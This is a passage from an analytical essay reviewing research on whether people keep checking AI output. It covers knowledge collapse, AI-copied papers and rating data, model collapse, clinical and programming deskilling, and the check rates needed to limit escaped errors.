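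Neither model is evidence of how much firms verify. The November model also assumes an owner can buy verification directly, so it leaves out the difficulty of getting an employee to check carefully when errors are rare. Because of that difficulty, a firm may not get the right amount of checking even if it wants it.

Premise 4, that nothing automatically rewards the people who keep checking, is therefore too strong. Someone who relies on an AI for their own tax return has a reason to check it, and so does a firm that pays for its AI's mistakes. But the reward for checking usually doesn't include what the check saves other people, and unlike trading profit, it doesn't rise just because others have stopped checking. Liability, bounties and legal duties can increase the reward, if someone sets them up and pays for them.

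## How shared knowledge and training data depend on people who check

When someone checks an AI's answer, other people can benefit. A programmer who tracks down a bug may post an explanation online, where other programmers read it and AI developers collect it as training data, but one who accepts the AI's fix has nothing to post. If enough people do the same, the evidence that people use to train and judge AI will consist more and more of earlier AI answers. This could be the feedback loop that premise 5 needs, in which less checking now leads to more errors later.

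### How good advice could destroy general knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community whose members need two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, concerns one case. In the model, knowing the symptoms is worthless to a doctor who knows nothing about diseases.

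The damage builds up as follows:

1. People put effort into understanding their own case. The same effort produces a little general knowledge, which everyone who comes later can use.
2. An AI starts giving good advice about each case, so people put in less effort.
3. People add less general knowledge, while the existing stock goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear.
4. With less general knowledge to apply, understanding a case becomes less useful, so people reduce their effort again.

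People have no private reason to keep up the supply of general knowledge, because each person's contribution is too small to affect their own results.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure both kinds of knowledge by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error in an estimate. The stock of general knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

1/(next stock) = 1/(stock + new contributions) + drift

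where drift is how much the world changes in each period.

Whether the stock falls to zero depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, which economists call the elasticity of effort. At an elasticity of 5, a 1% smaller reward reduces effort by about 5%. Collapse can become self-reinforcing only if the elasticity is above 4. Suppose people are doing just enough to maintain a small stock, and it halves. Maintaining the smaller stock takes a quarter as much effort. At an elasticity of 2, people cut their effort by half, so the stock recovers. At an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking.

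The table shows solutions to the model's equations for an elasticity of 5. The other values are invented, so only the pattern matters. (In the paper's notation, α = 1.2, σ² = Σ² = 1, λI = 10, λG × I = 10,000 and ΔX = 1.) A decision succeeds if the person's estimates of both the case and the general facts are close enough to the truth.

| Precision of AI advice | Case estimate close enough | General estimate close enough | Decision succeeds |
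|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 85% | 68% | 58% |
| 2 | 92% | 68% | 62% |
| 2.5 | 94% | 66% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 54% | 52% |
| 3.2 | 96% | 0% | 0% |

These are long-run results. Moderately precise advice helps, but above a precision of about 3.1, general knowledge vanishes however much of it the community starts with. At a precision of 3, it survives only if the community starts with at least about a tenth of the stock behind the 54% figure.

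When the elasticity is below 4, better advice still erodes general knowledge, but not in a sudden collapse. The stock of knowledge approaches zero only as the advice approaches perfection.

### Limiting the precision of AI

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who adds noise to AI advice, because welfare peaks when the advice is moderately precise. If general knowledge had fallen too low, the regulator would first suppress the advice completely, so that people had to learn for themselves. Once they had rebuilt that knowledge, the regulator would allow advice again, with a permanent limit on its precision.

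The limit would be hard to set because a regulator who slightly overestimated the safe level could cause knowledge to collapse. In the example, people do best at a precision between 2 and 2.5, not far below the level at which knowledge vanishes. In the model, the best limit for very large communities where collapse is possible is more than 80% of the collapse level.

In the model, helping people share what they learn is a safer remedy. Better sharing always increases welfare, and it allows AI advice to become more precise before shared knowledge collapses. AI could itself improve sharing by pooling what people know, but Acemoglu and colleagues find that this only delays the erosion of knowledge unless pooling improves fast enough as the advice does.

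They also consider general knowledge that AI creates itself, which they call synthetic data. This is most realistic where a program can check the results, as in games and formal proofs. If AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period, the stock can't fall to zero, but it still falls as AI advice improves. In reality, a better AI may also make more discoveries, as the hundreds of mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 suggest. The stock could then grow even though people contribute less.

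### Objections to the collapse model

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critical appraisal published in July 2026, Kallel and El Louadi make a similar point about AlphaFold, an AI system whose predicted protein structures any biologist can use. They also argue that AI could help people contribute more, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report.

Kallel and El Louadi's most damaging objection is that Acemoglu and colleagues never measured the elasticity of effort, although the possibility of collapse depends on it. Doctors and engineers may keep learning even when an AI gives good answers, because they have licences and reputations to protect and can be held legally liable, while people who care only about finishing a task may not. Kallel and El Louadi therefore expect the elasticity to vary widely between fields, so one field could lose its general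 knowledge while another kept it. They also doubt that any developer would agree to make its product worse, or that governments could enforce a worldwide limit on accuracy.

The best evidence for the model comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that activity there fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. That fits the prediction that people will contribute less. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company sites, where researchers can't see them. Outsiders lose access either way, but if the discussions only moved, people are still working out the problems.

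Kallel and El Louadi suggest testing the theory by checking whether AI advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped sharing knowledge. This would be a better test of their own version of the argument than of the original by Acemoglu and colleagues. In the original's main model, AI advice stays accurate but becomes useless because people no longer have the general knowledge to apply it.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is alike and lives for a single period, so generations never overlap. Real communities include older experts who spend much of their time teaching, correcting and preserving what others know. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in many societies help raise children and pass on skills long after having children of their own. An AI that gives good advice about individual cases doesn't remove an expert's reason for teaching.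 Such experts would keep adding to general knowledge when everyone else had stopped, so it could not fall to zero.

Mathematically, these experts have the same effect as a fixed flow of synthetic data. They rule out total collapse, but a few of them might maintain only a small stock of knowledge, and AI could still reduce what everyone else adds. Someone also has to pay them. Robbins wants AI developers to employ senior practitioners to audit a model's outputs over many years and turn the failures they find into new standards and training data. In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer argues that markets pay too little for validation and replication, and calls for public institutions that reward verification.

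### When research papers repeat an AI's mistake

Scientific literature is one of the main places where people pool general knowledge, and AI has made papers much easier to write. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models what happens when the effort needed to write papers falls faster than the effort needed to check them.

Each author in the model has a reputation, which is the chance that a paper of theirs is correct. Readers can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. Suppose a correct result is worth 1 to a reader, a wrong one does damage of 2, and the time a check takes is worth 0.2. Readers then check papers by authors with reputations between 20% and 90%, ignore authors below that range and trust those above it. As more papers compete for the same limited attention, the time a check takes becomes more valuable. If it is worth 0.5, readers check only authors with reputations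 between 50% and 75%. When writing takes almost no effort, readers check almost nothing and use a paper only if its author has a high enough reputation. If AI instead reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing, the range of authors that readers check widens again.

Readers might ask an AI to summarise the literature for them. Kuhle assumes that the summary reports the majority view on a yes-or-no question. Some authors work carefully, and each of their papers is right with probability q, independently of the others. The remaining papers, a share s of the total, all repeat one AI's answer. If that answer is wrong, only careful papers can be right, so the majority is right only if q(1 − s) is more than a half. This means that s must be less than

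1 − 1/(2q)

If careful papers are right 80% of the time, the limit is 37.5%. Suppose the AI is wrong and 350 of 1,000 papers repeat its answer. About 520 of the 650 careful papers are right, which is a majority of the 1,000, so the summary is right. If 400 papers repeat the AI's answer, only about 480 are right, and the summary is wrong.

Below the limit, a summary of a large literature is almost certain to be right, but above it, the summary is right only when the AI is. If the AI is right 90% of the time, crossing the limit raises the summary's error rate from almost zero to 10%, and everyone who relies on the summary makes the same mistakes.

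Making papers easier to write can push a field over the limit even if no more authors copy the AI, because those who already copy it can write many more papers. Suppose a tenth of authors copy, and independent work adds 1 unit of effort to each paper. Copied papers make up 18% of the literature when writing also takes 1 unit, and 55% when it takes 0.1 units.

AI peer review makes the problem worse if the reviewing AI favours papers that agree with it. Let r be the chance that it accepts a paper that contradicts its own answer. The limit then becomes 1 − 1/(q(1 + r)). With q at 0.8, this gives:

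| Chance that the AI reviewer accepts a paper that contradicts it | Share of copied papers above which the summary repeats the AI's mistakes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 16.7% |
| 25% | 0% |

When r is below 25%, the summary repeats the AI's mistakes even if nobody used AI to write a paper. Suppose the AI is wrong, r is 20%, and authors submit 1,000 careful papers. About 800 are right, and the AI accepts 160 of them. It also accepts all of the roughly 200 wrong papers, because they agree with it.

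Kuhle proposes basing summaries on a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review, so that reviewers can't filter out dissent. This restores the 37.5% limit but can't raise it. Preprint servers are also under strain. Kuhle notes that in October 2025, after a surge of AI-generated submissions, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review.

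The exact limit depends on strong assumptions. A summary that weighed the evidence in each paper could do better than one that counted votes, since one valid proof should outweigh any number of papers that assert the opposite. If AI-assisted authors adopted the AI's answer only half the time and otherwise worked independently, they could write up to 75% of the papers before a summary that counted votes failed. But careful authors who share data or methods may also share mistakes, which would make the majority less reliable.

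### Human data that an AI wrote

Kuhle's arithmetic also applies to the people who rate AI outputs for training. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on questions that the AI gets wrong. If 1% of them secretly copy the AI, the share of correct ratings on those questions falls from 70% to 69.3%. If 30% copy it, the share falls to 49%, and the developer rewards the AI's mistakes slightly more often than it corrects them.

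Early measurements suggested that copying from AI was widespread. Xu and Malkin cite a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues, which estimated that between 33% and 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model for a text summarisation task. The follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use*, asked 161 workers on Prolific to summarise scientific abstracts, which the researchers chose because the task is laborious for people and easy for AI. Up to 24% of participants used AI even when asked not to, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025).

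AI use appears much rarer across a wide range of tasks. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions to studies. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, only 1% of the submissions were ChatGPT-assisted, and that share did not rise between December 2022 and February 2026. The 5% of workers who used ChatGPT most often produced 64% of the assisted submissions.

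The 1% figure excludes help from other AI services, which about three-quarters of the workers also used. But all of the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, so they may have relied on it more than most people on Prolific do. Xu and Malkin's results for Mechanical Turk suggest that other platforms may be worse.

Over half of the assisted submissions included a choice, a rating or an exact answer. Developers collect similar responses when they ask people to compare two AI replies, but Prolific's own detector covers only open-ended text. Workers also had little reason to fear being caught, since they were paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and are known to have broken a ban on AI.

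Researchers don't always remove AI-written answers when they notice them. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers. Forty-four had noticed AI-written answers, and six of them had left such answers in their data without any special treatment. Training machine-learning models was a goal for 38 of the 100. Nine respondents used AI to help fill in the survey.

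Evidence about the contractors who train commercial models is thinner. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do this work. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that internal rules ban ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors from evaluation tasks. These reports show that some contractors copy from AI, but not how often.

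Copying at a rate of 1% would do little harm to training, since Wu had to corrupt at least a sixth of the labels to halve the strength of the reward signal. The harm could be much greater on particular tasks if the heaviest AI users did most of the rating. Cleaning the data might also make matters worse. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing raters who gave inconsistent answers reversed the majority's judgement of what was harmful on 18.6% of prompts. Copied answers can be highly consistent, so this kind of filter could increase their share.

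### Why the speed of retraining matters

Even raters who never copy an AI may hold opinions they got from one. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when developers retrain an AI on beliefs it has already influenced. Each person in the model starts with one independent piece of evidence and gets no more. People then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of people they know and with the AI's output, while the AI keeps moving towards a weighted average of people's current beliefs. Ideally, everyone would settle on the simple average of the starting beliefs.

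For example, suppose two-thirds of people belong to a majority group, and people are five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. Without AI, the majority's starting beliefs get 76% of the weight in the final consensus instead of the ideal 67%, because its members keep reinforcing one another. The table shows the majority's weight with an AI that trains on the two groups in proportion to their size.

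| Weight that people give the AI | AI keeps 10% of its previous output each round | AI keeps 90% of its previous output each round |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in both groups | 72% | 69% |
| 5% in the majority, 80% in the minority | 79% | 72% |

The AI's first output is a fair average of independent evidence. An AI that changes slowly stays close to that average, while one that changes quickly soon reflects beliefs that the majority has reinforced and the AI has influenced. In the second row, the minority relies heavily on the AI and the majority mostly ignores it, so the quickly changing AI gives the majority even more influence than the majority would have without AI.

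Developers can't know exactly who relies on their AI or who talks to whom, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for training weights that would improve learning across a broad range of cases. They prove that such weights exist only if the AI updates slowly enough. They also find that specialised AIs improve learning however fast they update, if each one learns from people with first-hand knowledge of its topic.

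These results suggest keeping a record of what people believed before they consulted the AI, because retraining on later opinions can't recover those earlier beliefs. They don't show that developers should retrain less often. Nobody in the model receives new evidence, so an AI loses nothing by holding on to old beliefs, but in a changing world an AI that is updated slowly would be slow to learn new facts.

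### How much fresh human data prevents decline

When developers train models repeatedly on AI output, rare information can disappear, a problem researchers call model collapse. Suppose 1% of texts mention a rare disease, and a model writes 100 texts to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case the successor can't learn about it from those texts. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when developers train only on synthetic data, but reports that they can reduce the problem by keeping their real data and adding to it.

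Researchers disagree about how much fresh human data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data makes an important difference. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, derive a much higher requirement, which grows as the number of possible outputs increases. In their model, the data for successive generations change according to

rate of change = (AI output − current data) + μ × (human data − current data) + training error

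where μ is the number of new human items for each new AI-written one.

The amount needed depends heavily on how much the AI exaggerates what is already common. Developers often make a model favour its likeliest outputs. Suppose people give answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the AI squares the odds, so that it would turn a 60:40 split into 69:31. If there is no training error and the data start at the human split, the equation gives these long-run results:

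| New human items per 100 AI-written items | Share of answer A in the long run |
|---|---|
| 10 | 96% |
| 100 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 61% |

With 10 human items per 100 AI-written ones, answer B almost disappears, although 40% of people would give it. But if the AI reproduced its data exactly, any steady supply of human data would eventually restore the 60:40 split. A 1% share of human data could therefore be enough for an AI that reproduces its data exactly, but far too little for one that doesn't.

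Marchi and colleagues derive an amount of human data that guarantees stability, but less may be enough. For two equally common answers and an AI that copies its data perfectly, their formula gives more than eight human items per AI-written one, although any positive amount would be enough. The amount matters more when there is training error. If errors keep pushing the data in one direction, the lasting distortion is the size of the push divided by μ, so halving the supply of human data doubles the distortion.

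Models have kept improving even though developers already train them on large amounts of synthetic data, so collapse is avoidable in practice. One likely reason is that developers filter the data. Marchi and colleagues say that filtering can delay the decline, but that its effectiveness depends on the quality of the verifier. A proof checker can reject false proofs without new human data, but an AI judge may accept errors it shares with the model that wrote the text.

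A developer also needs to know which data really came from people. Suppose a developer in the example above buys 100 human answers for every 100 AI-written ones, but the people it pays copy 30 of those answers from the AI. The true ratio of human to AI answers is then 70 to 130, and the long-run share of answer A rises from 75% to 84%, but the developer's records still show equal amounts of each.

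## Whether people who stop checking lose the skill

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating the routine parts of a job leaves people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people who no longer do the routine work get out of practice, so the better the automation, the less prepared they are to step in. Osano notes in *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) that four decades of research in aviation, medicine and process control have supported the idea.

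If practice maintains skill, deferring to AI now could lower the catch rate, q, later. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs with 200 errors, 80 errors escape even when people check everything. If lack of practice reduced the catch rate by a fifth, from 60% to 48%, 104 would escape. The AI's error rate would have to fall from 2% to about 1.5% to bring the number back to 80.

### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and not using it

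*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses "deskilling" for the loss of an ability someone already had, and "never-skilling" for the failure to develop one because AI did the work that would have built it. Someone may also keep a skill but not use it, perhaps because they are tired or expect the AI to notice any problem.

All three problems can cause the same poor performance, but they need different remedies. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully may only need a break or a reminder. A doctor who has lost the skill needs practice, and a trainee who never had it needs teaching.

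### Evidence from colonoscopy

Direct evidence of deskilling is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that showed deskilling in medicine.

That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. It was on some days and off others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

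In the three months before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

Other changes could explain some of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different kinds of patients. About two-thirds of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors' rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Doctors or centres with unusually high rates at the start might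 have moved closer to the average anyway.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. But when the Polish doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced. Perhaps they had become less careful even with its help, but a change in patients or workload could also explain the drop.

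A follow-up in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
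|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23%, so the study can't rule out a modest loss. The less experienced doctors were about 17 months further into the study by the last phase, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

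Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. They suggest that any harm may fade once the AI is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors had probably stopped using their skill fully rather than lost it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this explanation, in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. But most workplaces will keep the AI, so a temporary effect could last as long as people keep using it.

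### Learning with an AI's help

Randomised experiments provide better evidence about acquiring skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software engineers complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, and the others had only documentation and web search.

The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the others averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group had particular trouble with debugging, the skill people need to find errors in AI-written code. Using AI also saved them little time. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* gives averages of about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

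How engineers used the assistant seemed to affect how much they learned. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored at least 65%, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use it, so the more capable or curious ones may have been the ones who asked conceptual questions. The experiment also measured only what people learned from two short tasks, and some might have caught up with more practice.

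Bastani and colleagues' trial gives firmer evidence that the AI's design matters. About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with unrestricted access did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Osano notes that a version of the tutor that gave hints and withheld answers did not have the same negative effect.

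Even brief use of an AI assistant can affect how well people work without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants a series of fraction problems. Some participants had an assistant that already had the answers, but the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had it.

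That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, which removed more weak participants from the group without AI. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, they based exclusions on a test taken before the AI was available. The gap shrank, with the AI group scoring 71% and the group without AI scoring 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers scored 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints scored 76%, but this comparison can't show that asking for answers caused the lower scores.

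Fifteen minutes is too short a time for people to forget fractions. The participants had probably missed some practice or become less willing to make an effort, especially as their pay didn't depend on correct answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people not using a skill than about people losing it.

None of this proves that AI is eroding skills across society. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled studies can measure learning but cover few people, while companies' usage records cover many people but don't show what they learned.

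### Checks that need less skill than the work

People who lose the ability to do a task can sometimes still check the result. Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes many attempts, but anyone who can multiply can confirm an AI's answer of 89 and 97. Osano calls this a bounded check because it confirms a result with little effort, without repeating the work.

An unbounded check takes about as much skill as doing the work, and sometimes more. For example, suppose an AI uses an equation to predict how a fish population will grow. A student can put the solution back into the equation to see whether it balances, but that won't show whether the AI chose the right kind of equation. Judging that choice requires knowing about both mathematics and fish.

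Many AI outputs need both kinds of check:

| AI output | A bounded check | What an unbounded check must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Solution to an equation | Put it back into the equation | Whether the equation describes the problem |
| Quotation from a court case | Find it in the published judgment | Whether the case applies to this client |
| Computer program | Run it on inputs with known answers | Whether it is secure and does what users need |
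| Contract | Compare its names, dates and sums with the agreed terms | Whether an important clause is missing |
| Plan for an AI agent | Confirm that it stays within its budget and permissions | Whether the plan will work and what harm it could do |

Deskilling mainly threatens unbounded checks. A lawyer who hasn't drafted a contract for years can still compare the dates in one but may not notice a missing clause. Osano adds that people are poor judges of whether they have understood technical material, so they may not realise they can no longer check it. For instance, undergraduates assessing mathematical proofs may rely on the format and symbols instead of the logic.

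Osano proposes that students learn to do a type of work before they delegate it, and delegate only what they can verify. Whether they must learn by doing the work by hand is an open question. If AI can teach people to recognise a bad proof without having them write many of their own, losing practice at writing proofs would matter less.

### How agents may wear down their overseers

Most AI agents' work needs unbounded checks, and the overseer often has to make them while the agent is running. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that current agents weaken the abilities these checks require.

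Human oversight of an AI agent could weaken in several ways. The agent may produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them. It may ask for permission so often that the user starts approving requests without paying attention. Because the agent does most of the work, the user may know less about the situation when something goes wrong. Over a longer period, experts may lose practice, and newcomers may never become experts. Rest could restore the user's attention, but not expertise that was lost or never developed.

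Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while following a complicated plan. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt in time.

The argument about attention is plausible, and the evidence on rare errors and automation bias supports it. The argument about lasting skill loss is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues offer no measurements of their own, and much of the research they cite concerns people who used AI to do a task, not people who supervised an agent. A direct test would follow the same overseers through months of supervising agents, measure how many planted errors they then caught, and compare their results with those of similar people who had kept doing the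 work themselves.

### When skill settles at a lower level

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model how AI help affects skill in the long run. In a simple version, a worker's output depends on the sum of skill (s), AI help (a) and effort (e). The worker adds effort until the total reaches x*, the point at which more effort would cost more than it was worth. Effort is therefore

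e = x* − s − a

or zero if skill and AI help already exceed x*. Each unit of AI help replaces a unit of effort. Effort increases the chance that skill will improve, while skill decays at a steady rate.

Suppose skill is either 0 or 4, and x* is 10. Each month, a low-skilled worker has a 2% chance of becoming highly skilled, plus 2 percentage points for each unit of effort. A highly skilled worker has a 10% chance of losing the skill. The first 10 units of skill, help and effort each produce one unit of output, and any more produce half a unit each. With these invented numbers, the model settles as follows:

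| AI help | Effort of a low-skilled worker | Share of workers who are highly skilled | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 69% | 10.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 58% | 10.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 29% | 10.43 |
| 10 | 0 | 17% | 10.33 |
| 12 | 0 | 17% | 11.33 |

As AI help rises from 0 to 9, output rises by 4% while the share of highly skilled workers falls by more than half. A manager who tracked only output would see an improvement, but far fewer people could make an unbounded check. Between 9 and 10, output also falls because the loss of skilled workers outweighs the extra help. Above 10, the AI contributes enough for output to rise again.

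Aouad and colleagues prove that, in their model, more AI help can't raise long-run skill and lowers it whenever the help reduces the effort that builds skill. How far skill falls depends heavily on how fast people forget. Even with 10 units of AI help, 95% of workers would be highly skilled if highly skilled workers had a 0.1% chance of losing their skill each month instead of 10%. Basic skills that people rarely forget are therefore safer than advanced ones they have just learned.

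The model leaves out the possibility that AI teaches people while helping them. It also assumes that workers ignore how today's effort affects their future skill, although Aouad and colleagues report that output can still fall when workers plan ahead.

### Whether people can replace or maintain lost skills

Some skills may not be worth keeping. Osano notes that people got worse at mental arithmetic after calculators spread, but there was no wider collapse in mathematical ability, as many had feared there would be. Students still learned the basics first, and calculators did a narrow job reliably. Generative AI, however, attempts almost every part of a task, and its mistakes can look like correct answers. The calculator example is therefore most reassuring where an independent check can catch the AI's errors.

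Organisations could also schedule practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends regular work without AI, comparing it to the requirement that pilots sometimes fly without autopilot. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They also suggest planting errors in an agent's work and giving overseers who miss them a break, a different task or more training.

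There is little evidence that scheduled practice helps people who oversee AI keep their skills. The Polish doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, yet their detection rate in those examinations fell. If the AI caused the fall, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. But the doctors were not doing exercises designed to maintain their skill, and practice with feedback might have worked better.

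Tests without AI could show who still has the skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to the rosters of elite contests. The researchers suggest that qualifying for these contests selects people who use AI to add to their practice rather than replace it. If so, AI-free tests would be useful for choosing overseers, even if the tests don't make anyone more skilled.

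AI can also teach, though the evidence from medicine is mixed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later scored better on measures of colonoscopy quality than those who trained without it. But they studied only six doctors and used existing records instead of assigning the training at random. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found more polyps while using AI but showed no clear lasting benefit.

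People may not choose to learn when they can get the answer instead. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the assistant could give hints or solutions. Of those with access, 61% said they used it mainly to get answers, and 27% used it for hints or clarification. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

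## How much independent checking must remain

People who check less may also get worse at checking, so an organisation that cuts back on checks needs to know how far it can safely go. That depends on what the checks are for. To limit how many errors escape, people may have to check nearly every output. To measure how often the AI is wrong, they need a certain number of checks, which may cover only a tiny share of the outputs. To deter faults, they need a check rate that depends on the gain from producing a fault and the penalty when someone finds it.

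### Keeping escaped errors below a limit

Errors escape at a rate of p(1 − vq), where p is the AI's error rate, v the check rate and q the catch rate. To keep escaped errors at or below a tolerated rate, t, the check rate must be at least

v = (1 − t/p)/q

Suppose an AI is wrong 2% of the time, and a company can tolerate errors in 1% of the outputs it uses. Its reviewers have to catch half of the errors. If a check reveals 60% of errors, they must check 0.5/0.6, or 83%, of the outputs. If a check reveals only 45%, even checking every output would not catch enough errors.

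Near the limit, small changes in the AI's error rate make a big difference. With the same 1% tolerance and a catch rate of 0.6, the company needs these check rates:

| AI error rate | Check rate needed |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | 0% |
| 1.2% | 28% |
| 1.5% | 56% |
| 2% | 83% |
| 2.5% | 100% |
| 3% | No check rate is enough |

If users started giving the AI harder tasks and its error rate rose from 1% to 2.5%, the company would go from needing no checks to having to check everything. It might struggle to do so if it had already laid off its reviewers.

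Serious errors usually need a stricter limit. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake in 0.1% of outputs and the company can tolerate 0.01%, reviewers have to catch 90% of those mistakes. If they notice fewer than 90% of the dangerous mistakes in the outputs they check, they will miss that target even if they check every output.

The formula also assumes that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one. In the 83% example, if they did this to 1% of the right answers they checked, they would add errors to 0.8% of all outputs. The final error rate would then be 1.8%, only slightly below the AI's 2%. If they did it to more than about 1.2% of the right answers they checked, checking would add more errors than it removed.

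### Measuring the error rate

An AI that is wrong less than 1% of the time needs no checks under that 1% limit, but somebody has to find out that its error rate is so low. Suppose people check N outputs chosen at random and find no errors. Each check had a probability pq of finding one, so the chance of finding none was (1 − pq)^N. This chance drops to 5% when Npq is about 3. With 95% confidence, the error rate is therefore below

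3/(Nq)

Showing that an AI errs less than 0.1% of the time takes 3,000 perfect checks, or 6,000 if each check has a 50% chance of revealing an error. The total number of outputs hardly matters. Three thousand checks are 30% of 10,000 outputs but only 0.03% of 10 million, and they support almost the same conclusion. (When the sample is a large part of the total, slightly fewer will do. For 10,000 outputs, about 2,600 perfect checks are enough.)

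Epidemiologists use the same rule to show that a disease is rare. *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* applies it to 1,248 stored animal samples from Thailand. If none tested positive, the virus would probably be present in fewer than 0.24% of the animals. That many samples would almost certainly include a positive if 0.5% of animals carried the virus, but would have only a 71% chance of including one if 0.1% did. This method cannot prove complete absence, which would require a perfect test of the whole population, according to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*.

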